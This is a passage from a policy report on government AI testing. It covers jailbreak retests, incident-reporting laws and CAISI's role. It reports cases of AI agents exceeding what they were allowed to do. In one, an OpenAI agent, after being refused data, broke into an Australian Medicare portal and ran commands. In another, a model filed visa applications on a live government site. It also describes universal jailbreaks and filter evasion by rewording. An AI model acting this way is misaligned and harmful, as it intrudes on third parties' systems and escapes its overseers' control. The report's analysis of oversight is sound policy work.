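These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. In the extreme case, each of the institute's eight requests either always works or never does, so repeating them adds no information. The institute then has eight observations instead of 40, and an upper bound of 31% that another 259 repeats of the same requests wouldn't lower.

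If Developer A trained its filter on the transcripts in the institute's report, the filter may recognise the old wording but miss the same technique in different words. The tester should therefore leave some of its successful attacks out of the report and use them in the retest.

Blocking a known jailbreak does little to show whether a model will resist new ones, as OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 illustrates. The company spent over 700,000 hours of computing on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and after further fixes its success rate fell to 0%. UK AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round. They could see the filter's decisions and reasoning, which real attackers can't, so their speed overstates how easily an outsider could do the same.

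The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new filter also refers to the specific technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or a separate result for variations.

The institute in the example therefore adds two tests. In the first, it makes 300 attempts, each with a different request and a reworded version of the technique. In the second, it sends 300 harmless coding questions to the old and new versions of Larch 2. Before seeing any results, it tells Developer A that the fix will pass if the upper bound on the success rate of the varied attempts is below 1%.

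| Test, 1–2 April 2027 | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight requests, five times each | 12 of 40 succeed | 0 of 40 succeed |
| 300 varied attempts | Not run | 9 of 300 succeed (95% interval about 2–6%) |
| 300 harmless coding questions | 6 blocked | 24 blocked |

The fix fails despite passing the original test perfectly, and it blocks four times as many harmless questions. Developer A retrains the filter on a wider range of examples and delivers a second version on 19 April. The institute writes 300 new variations, because the developer has now seen some of the old ones, and none succeeds. This puts the upper bound on the success rate just under 1%, so the institute publishes its summary on 30 April as planned, including the number of harmless questions blocked.

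The earlier clean attempts don't count towards the second result because they tested a different filter. A developer also can't keep submitting versions until one passes. A version with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is 23%. The tester should report how many versions it tested, or demand a larger clean sample after each failure.

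The final retest has to use the configuration that customers will get, which UK AISI could not do with GPT-5.5. The attacks should then go into a permanent set that the tester reruns whenever the developer releases a model or loosens a filter. Anthropic launched Opus 5 with Fable 5's safeguards, except that it allowed one category of request about vulnerabilities in source code. A change like that may be sensible, but it can reopen an old flaw.

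Numbers alone don't measure how much effort a new attack takes. The institute's staff took two days to find the original technique. Giving new testers the fixed model for two days, or preferably longer, would show whether they could find another technique as quickly.

### Which fixes become public

Published cases make fixing look more successful than it probably is. A developer has little reason to describe a flaw it hasn't fixed, and often has good reason not to, because the description could help attackers. Suppose a tester reports 12 flaws, and the developer fixes eight and writes about four of those. Readers see only flaws that were fixed, when a third of the reported flaws are still open.

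The fixes reported in the September 2025 accounts may be real, but we can't tell from these cases how often a government finding leads to a fix. OpenAI says it triaged more than a dozen of UK AISI's reports and that "some" led to each kind of fix, but it doesn't say how many remained open. Both companies also used the cases to show that their voluntary work with governments was succeeding.

The 2026 cards are better evidence because they include bad news. OpenAI published UK AISI's expectation that more jailbreaks would be found, and Anthropic published a jailbreak that UK AISI was still extending. Developers sometimes disclose unfinished work, then, at least in general terms. Neither card includes an account of what happened to each finding.

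Outside reviewers can't easily supply what system cards leave out. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable they are. Its reviewers worked from the documents and did not evaluate the models directly. Reviewers working this way can identify an unsupported claim, but they can't find a flaw that nobody reported. If a card lists no government findings, they also can't easily tell whether the government testers found nothing or never had the model.

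Developers could publish these figures without revealing any technique: how many flaws the testers reported, how many the developer reproduced, how many fixes passed an independent retest, how many risks the developer accepted, and how long the oldest open flaw has gone unfixed. The tester should publish its own figures so that readers can check whether the two sets agree.

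## Reporting incidents to public authorities

A developer can mostly choose what to publish about a flaw it fixes, but it has less choice when its model causes serious harm. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers to report such harm to a public authority. US agencies also asked for these reports in the voluntary practices they issued in October 2026. A law adds a definition of the events that count, a deadline, a named recipient, rules on who may read the report, and a penalty for failing to report.

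### What the laws require

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (in practice, one of the most capable models) must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which gives signatories 2 days for a first report if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

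The first report can therefore be short and partly wrong. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The duty in the Act still applies to a provider that hasn't signed the code, but the provider has to show that it meets the duty in some other way.

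California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
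- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois largely copied this list and shortened the deadline. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315.

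| Law | In force | Trigger | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
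| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |
| Illinois SB 315 | Core duties from 1 January 2028 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
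| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Illegal content or misuse of the model | "Promptly" | The competent authorities |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | No trigger for a single incident | None | Science ministry, for general safety measures |

The Illinois date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), where it appears at the top of a list of core duties that includes incident reports. The wording of the Illinois deadline comes from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

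China's reporting duty mainly covers content. A provider that finds illegal material or misuse has to stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's indicator. China also has general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, but they apply to whoever runs the affected network, so if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it. South Korea's Act requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to send the ministry the results, but it sets no deadline for reporting a particular event.

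Some summaries of these deadlines differ from the statutes, so the statutes are the safer source for anyone who has to meet them. In the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the 15 days run from the incident, but in the text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, they run from its discovery. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a 24-hour deadline for any incident involving death or serious injury. Under the statute, that deadline applies only if the danger is still imminent, so a developer that learns of a death after the danger has passed has 15 days. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the 2-day and 5-day limits to the AI Act, but for general-purpose models they appear only in the Code.

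The penalties vary much more than the triggers do. California requires all frontier developers to report, but it can fine only large ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above that threshold and trivial for the biggest developers. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

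California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November.

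OpenAI's security team had documented its agent's breach of the Medicare web portal by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It reported that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach two weeks later and complained that the company had taken "way too long", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

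Suppose each of the laws in the table had applied. This does not imply that OpenAI breached any of them. The agent entered an Australian system, and the New York and Illinois duties had not yet taken effect. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that government sources thought a breach unlikely even under Australian law.

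| Rule | Deadline if the clock starts on 12 August | Deadline if it starts on 18 June | Would the event have qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 17 August | 23 June | Arguable |
| California (15 days) | 27 August | 3 July | Almost certainly not |
| New York (72 hours) | 15 August, if the count starts with knowledge | 21 June | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois (72 hours) | 15 August | 21 June | Almost certainly not |

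Counting from the later starting date, every deadline would have passed 14 to 26 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the last column matters more than the dates. The deadlines under the three state laws would never have started, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's five-day limit comes closest to applying. The agent did carry out a cyberattack, though a lawyer could argue that reading file names and aggregate statistics on an old portal wasn't a "serious" breach. Services Australia rated the impact as low.

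California had already considered a stronger case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The state's view was that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### Why "on becoming aware" matters

OpenAI had documented the agent's break-in within 55 days, but none of those days would count if reporting deadlines ran from when a company becomes aware of an incident. If OpenAI had delayed its review until December, its deadlines would have moved to December too, and a company that never searched its logs would never have a deadline. If deadlines ran from the incident itself, OpenAI would have missed the EU's five-day limit on 23 June, probably before anyone there knew there was something to report.

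A better solution is to keep the awareness rule and also require companies to monitor for incidents. OpenAI has proposed something like this for California's SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach would fit that description fairly well. Legislators could also count the reporting deadline from when a company should have known about an incident, for example the day its own monitor raised an alarm that nobody read.

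Reporting deadlines also depend on what a company has to be aware of before the clock starts. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, but OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July. The Code starts the clock when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the five days would have run out on 25 July, not 21 July. Illinois starts the clock once a company has facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, to discourage companies from waiting for certainty. California's law uses the word "discovering", which leaves more room for argument. A developer should record when staff first suspected an incident, when they confirmed it and when they decided that the law applied, because a regulator may later count the deadline from the earliest of the three.

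The date of 12 August in the Medicare case is uncertain. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by then, but someone may have seen the transcript days earlier. If so, every deadline in the middle column would be earlier by the same number of days.

A deadline also does little good if the report goes to the wrong place. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They didn't confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. The same day, they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but a named, permanently staffed contact point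 would have shortened the rest.

None of the American laws would have provided that contact point, because they require developers to report to their own regulator, which may have no connection with the victim. If OpenAI had reported the breach to California, officials there could have forwarded the report to the federal government, but the statute doesn't list foreign governments as permitted recipients. A developer whose agent enters a system abroad therefore needs separate procedures for notifying its regulator and the victim.

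An Australian taskforce is examining gaps in the country's law on reporting, enforcement and cyber defence. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton complained that OpenAI's notice had not been timely, complete or properly addressed. The government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, The Insider reports.

### What companies have filed so far

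The public can't tell how many incident reports California has received under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to CalMatters (2025), a records request won't produce the reports, and legislators and the governor may get copies with trade secrets removed. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Even a first report showing no incidents would be informative, since it would cover the year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed break-ins by their models.

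New York opened an online portal on 10 November so that large developers can register by 1 January, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes. Illinois's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2029, according to Carahsoft, which sells software to governments. The EU's AI Office has not published any incident figures either.

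Almost everything outsiders know about this year's incidents therefore comes from voluntary statements, the victims and the press. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. According to an Australian official's summary of press coverage, OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation.

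These timetables start when the company decides that an incident is ready to report, so it has even more control over the deadline than it would if they started when it became aware of the incident.

### The OECD framework and the trouble with adding up reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, describe the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data and the model. The framework has no legal force, and a country can adopt the criteria while keeping its own rules on who reports and when.

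The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". The OECD's definition of an incident is wider than those in the American state laws, which mostly require death, injury or catastrophe.

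The Medicare breach shows how these definitions differ. It wouldn't appear in California's statistics. A European official might record one serious cybersecurity breach or none. An analyst using the OECD's terms would probably call it a hazard, or an incident if unauthorised access to files counts as a violation of somebody's rights. It would be a control incident under the October guidance from US agencies, whatever harm it did. If someone merged the four databases and found ten times as many incidents in one country as in another, the difference might be due entirely to the definitions.

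Reporting systems can also differ in whether they cover security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) leaves these out because its subject is harm that the system causes. SB 53 includes some of them, such as the theft of weights that leads to a death. Authorities also have to agree on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could be counted as one incident (a model that left its practice environment), two (one for each month in which it did so) or 20 (one for each application).

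Missing details are harder to fix than inconsistent labels. California's reporting form has to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the model was in internal use. The EU's signatories have to supply a timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. An analyst can cut a European report down to California's four items, but would need more information from the company to fill in the OECD's 29 criteria from a Californian report.

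From 2028, a developer whose model causes a disaster may have to report it to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. California will publish only anonymised totals. If New York and Illinois do the same, a reader who adds up the three states' totals could count one disaster three times. The first authority to receive a report could prevent this by giving the event a random reference number, which the developer would quote in every other report. Each authority should also record the facts of the harm separately from the legal category, so that someone using another definition can reclassify the event.

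SB 53 includes a second way to avoid duplicate reports. California may designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standard is equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that chooses the substitute violates state law if it then fails to comply with it. The October practices are unlikely to be designated because they are voluntary.

Even with shared definitions, someone would still have to read the reports. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention and Preparedness* (2026) describes a closed session at the Athens Roundtable on the institutions and infrastructure governments would need in order to build on the OECD's work.

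### Too many reports or too few

Supporters of a high threshold worry that a low one would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Agents take many odd actions, and a company that fears a fine will report all of them to be safe. The Medicare email shows the risk, since a warning about a real breach sat in an inbox for a day and a half alongside tips from the public. Very short deadlines make this worse, because after 72 hours a company may know little more than that something happened.

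Those who want more reporting can reply that a short first notice doesn't need to be complete. The EU's staged reports let a company correct earlier information, and California allows amended reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists triage among the decisions California has to get right at the start, along with ensuring the state gets enough information on serious incidents. A form with a few tick boxes for the type of harm and whether it is continuing would let staff sort most reports in minutes.

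Their own worry is that incidents will go unreported. A law that did not cover the Hugging Face attack will probably miss most warnings of something worse. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now thinks California should have adopted his broader original bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Voluntary disclosure can be slow. OpenAI took four weeks to notify Services Australia after documenting the breach, even after a summer of close attention from Congress and the press. That delay weakens one possible defense of the narrower law, which is that the public found out about the Hugging Face attack anyway and that SB 53 is meant for catastrophes.

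As with near-misses, fear of liability can make companies less candid about serious incidents. In response, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission's assurance can't stop a court from looking at the facts in a report. According to Hoefer, researchers at GovAI, a think tank, want reporting laws to cover near-misses and encourage candid, early reports.

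Some incidents would go unreported even if every developer were candid. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A criminal who released such a worm wouldn't report it, and the model might be too small for its developer to be required to file a report. Authorities can learn of these cases only from victims and independent researchers. California lets members of the public report incidents, but officials are only required to review reports from developers.

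*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, based on the experience of other industries. For frontier models, the mandatory part should have two levels. A developer would send a brief notice within 72 hours whenever its model got past a third party's security controls, and a full report only if the harm was serious or the regulator asked for one. The notice would go to both the regulator and the victim, and a company that sent it on time would not be fined for what it disclosed. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by 15 August.

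## How test results feed into guidance, purchasing and release decisions

In the United States, NIST's testing centre can find a problem in a model but can't order anyone to act on it. NIST can turn the centre's findings into guidance, agencies can use them to choose what to buy, and officials can use them to decide whether to hold back a model.

### Guidance

NIST's best-known guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which gives voluntary advice to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is for developers whose models might help someone build a weapon or attack a network. It advises them to measure and control that risk before release. Experience from testing is most useful for the advice on measurement.

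The work on agents shows how a finding becomes guidance. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute described its first experiments in hijacking AI office assistants and released its improved test code. The institute, which became CAISI, then built its automated red-teaming system. NIST told its advisers in March 2026 that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt their methods after a failure. CAISI also asked the public how to secure agents, received about 400 submissions, and held a workshop to classify the tools that agents use. Guidelines on agent security were still listed as "upcoming" 14 months after the first experiments.

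Guidance can appear much faster. The October 2026 practices on control incidents, which drew on CAISSI's testing experience, came out three months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

Guidance reaches organisations that will never see an unreleased model, such as a hospital setting up an AI assistant. But test findings lose most of their detail when they become guidance. The hospital can't tell whether a recommendation is based on hundreds of runs or on one odd result, so NIST should say which tests support each practice, even if it has to leave out the names of the models.

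Some changes to the guidance do not come from test results. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its future work.

### Purchasing

A government can demand test results from its suppliers without a new law, because it can buy from someone else. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government. CAISI works with the GSA on evaluating the systems that agencies buy. NIST's presentation lists the agreement but doesn't describe the tests. There is little public evidence that a CAISI result has ever decided a purchase.

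Buyers need to know how a product will behave in their own offices, with their own files and permissions. Suppose an agency is choosing between two assistants that read staff email. Testers hide hostile instructions in messages and make 200 attempts to hijack each assistant. They succeed 12 times with the first assistant and twice with the second. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the agency might pay more for the second assistant. But if the supplier replaces the underlying model six months later, the result no longer applies. The contract should require notice of such changes and include funding for a retest.

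Confidentiality is a harder problem. CAISI's agreements with developers provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and test methods. CAISI may therefore know about an unfixed flaw in a product that another agency is about to buy, but be unable to warn that agency. GSA could solve this by requiring bidders to let the buyer see CAISI's results for the product.

Under that condition, a developer that expects a bad result to lose it a contract has less reason to give CAISI an early version of its next model. It may be better for the agencies to run the purchasing tests themselves, using methods and software from CAISI. The AI Action Plan asks for guidelines to help agencies conduct their own evaluations.

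### The release decisions of 2026

In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Test results were available in both cases, but it is hard to show that they determined what officials did.

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the block, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence. Commerce formally made the decision, but it resulted from a struggle between people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials in the first discussions, none of whom worked for CAISI.

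Testing probably mattered more to the decision to lift the block. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing Politico, reports that Fall was behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives on restoring access. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic's fix. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said the company had addressed the government's safety concerns. But Bessent and Wiles had also pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, so the decision might have been the same without the tests.

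Anthropic claimed that much weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. CAISI could have tested this part of the dispute by giving those models the same requests and comparing the answers. If the weaker models did equally well, blocking Fable 5 would have protected very few people. CAISI may have run this comparison, but the government has not published one.

Even less is known about GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed the model and then approved it. The approval can't have depended on tests finding no problems, since UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected to find more. Officials may have decided that OpenAI's fixes and monitoring reduced the risk enough. That would be a defensible reason, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing what standard officials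 applied.

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to make such reviews more regular. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The order's benchmark determines only which models officials review. Officials would still need to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result, for instance by asking for a delay until a retest, and to record their reasons if they then decided otherwise.

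### The centre in 2026

The centre lost leaders, publicity and influence over the year.

- In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Fall replaced him.
- In May Commerce took down a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.
- In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.
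- In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. Fall resigned the same month.
- In August Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.
- In November the centre still had no permanent head, and former officials said its staff were informally reporting to a White House office.

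Fall's departure may have been less disruptive than it looked. A department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was already assessing candidates for the permanent job. But the job had been vacant for more than three months by 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

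The publication halt applies to CAISI's findings about particular systems, while NIST has continued to publish guidance and test methods. CAISI's earlier public assessments included two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company choosing between an American model and a Chinese one has therefore lost a useful source of information, though CAISI, as part of the US government, has a stake in the comparison.

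Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, and Transformer at about $15 million for 2026. The figures are compatible because Transformer's includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Both outlets' figures also imply similar budgets for UK AISI, at roughly $80–90 million. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wants a respected tester to examine its models has a commercial reason to ask for this, but the request also suggests that developers don't consider the centre too intrusive.

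### Independence and influence

Critics of the new reporting arrangement worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The account of the arrangement comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The worry is still reasonable, because the administration had already removed one director and stopped the reports while the centre was part of NIST.

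The administration put National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton in charge of its Super Intelligence Force and involved Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, makes the related objection that this frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A centre that answers to those officials might well spend more on cyber tests than on testing whether a model treats benefit claimants fairly.

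Others argue that working closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The June decisions lend this some support, because the officials making them could exclude CAISI from their discussions despite its technical expertise and its place in a respected scientific agency. Testers who report directly to those officials have a better chance of being heard before a decision.

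This influence is useful only if the testers can report unwelcome results. The White House could let the centre brief it directly while NIST kept control of the test plan, the written findings and the director's job. The centre should also send each finding to the relevant committees of Congress, in a classified version if necessary, when it sends it to the White House. Officials could then overrule the testers on policy grounds, but would find it much harder to alter their findings.

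### The White House accord and outside auditors

On 29 September six technology executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a meeting with Trump. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page text as deliberately light-touch.

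Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control that the accord asks of each company. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards. An independent board committee receives reports from both.

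An outside auditor can find out from a developer's records and staff whether anyone responded to the monitor's alarms, which no testbed can measure. Such audits are a useful addition to testing after a summer in which developers took weeks or months to discover what their agents had done.

The weakness is that the company hires the auditor. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dismiss them. Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. A government tester might therefore never learn that an auditor had found a broken safeguard in the model it was testing.

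At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on the first dates, according to CNA.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so the first audits may measure a company against rules it wrote for itself. Such an audit can still reveal whether the company broke its rules, but it won't show whether the rules were adequate. The first audit reports should at least state which standard the auditor used, what access the company refused and who else received the findings.

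At the same meeting, the officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA's summary of the White House statement does not say which agency made the assessment or how. If the centre had tested the discoveries, it could support the assessment by publishing its methods and a summary of the results, without helping anyone break a code.

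Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord allows for its measures to become "laws or regulations" later. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if companies are to rely on internal teams and hired evaluators. Any testing that depends on classified knowledge would still need government testers. They could also use the hired evaluators' work, but only if the evaluators were allowed to tell the government what they find.

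### Proposals to put testing into law

The centre exists by administrative decision, but two Senate bills would put parts of federal AI testing into law.

The older bill is the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act of 2025. Senator Luján and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on 7 May 2025, as MeriTalk reported. It would have NIST and the Department of Energy run a pilot testbed, with a working group to develop standards for performance, reliability, security, privacy and bias. It also calls for a public testing strategy and a report to Congress, according to *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2025). The sponsors presented it partly as a way to make the systems that agencies use trustworthy, so it relates more closely to purchasing than the other bill does.

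S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill of February 2026, would go further by establishing the centre within NIST by law and requiring NIST and the Energy Department to set up a joint testbed programme within a year. Developers of models, agents and robots could volunteer their products for testing. The programme would have to prioritise security vulnerabilities, using classified testbeds where necessary.

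The bill's confidentiality rules could hinder the joint programme. Only the company and NIST may see confidential material. If read strictly, this rule would exclude the Energy Department, which is supposed to help run the tests, and would keep a purchasing agency from seeing the material without the company's agreement. NIST could give other agencies "aggregated, deidentified" information, but that is of little use to a buyer who needs to know about one product. The bill also doesn't specify whether a flaw that NIST discovers counts as the company's confidential content. Congress should specify that it doesn't, because a company could otherwise use the rule to hide the test result.

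The bill would give NIST no new enforcement power. This would help keep developers willing to volunteer, but it would leave officials and companies free to ignore the findings.

The bill wouldn't do much for the centre's budget either. Its part on testing sets no funding level for the centre, and the national laboratories would normally have to charge for their computers and experts. If a classified test cost $500,000 (an invented figure), ten tests a year would use up half of a $10 million budget. The bill does allow the charge to be waived, and a separate section deals with hiring technical experts.

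The joint programme would end seven years after the bill became law, though the centre would continue. An evaluation would be due within three years of the programme's start, leaving Congress at least three years to renew or change it. This arrangement is sensible for a new field, provided agencies don't put off building expensive classified facilities because the programme might end.

| Problem | TEST AI Act | S. 3952 |
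|---|---|---|
| The centre has no statutory basis | Covers a NIST–Energy pilot | Solved |
| Small budget | Sponsors announced no new money | Mostly unsolved; the laboratories would usually charge |
| Directors come and go | Not addressed | No fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| Reports on models have stopped | A public strategy and a report to Congress, but not results for each model | NIST may publish aggregated information but doesn't have to |
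| Officials and companies can ignore findings | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| The White House can lean on testers | Not addressed | Partly; the centre must stay in NIST, but informal reporting could continue |
| Buyers can't see confidential results | Standards might help buyers compare products | Could make this worse |

Neither bill appears to have become law. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Transformer wrote in July that the centre's duties were still not in statute. If the bills haven't passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

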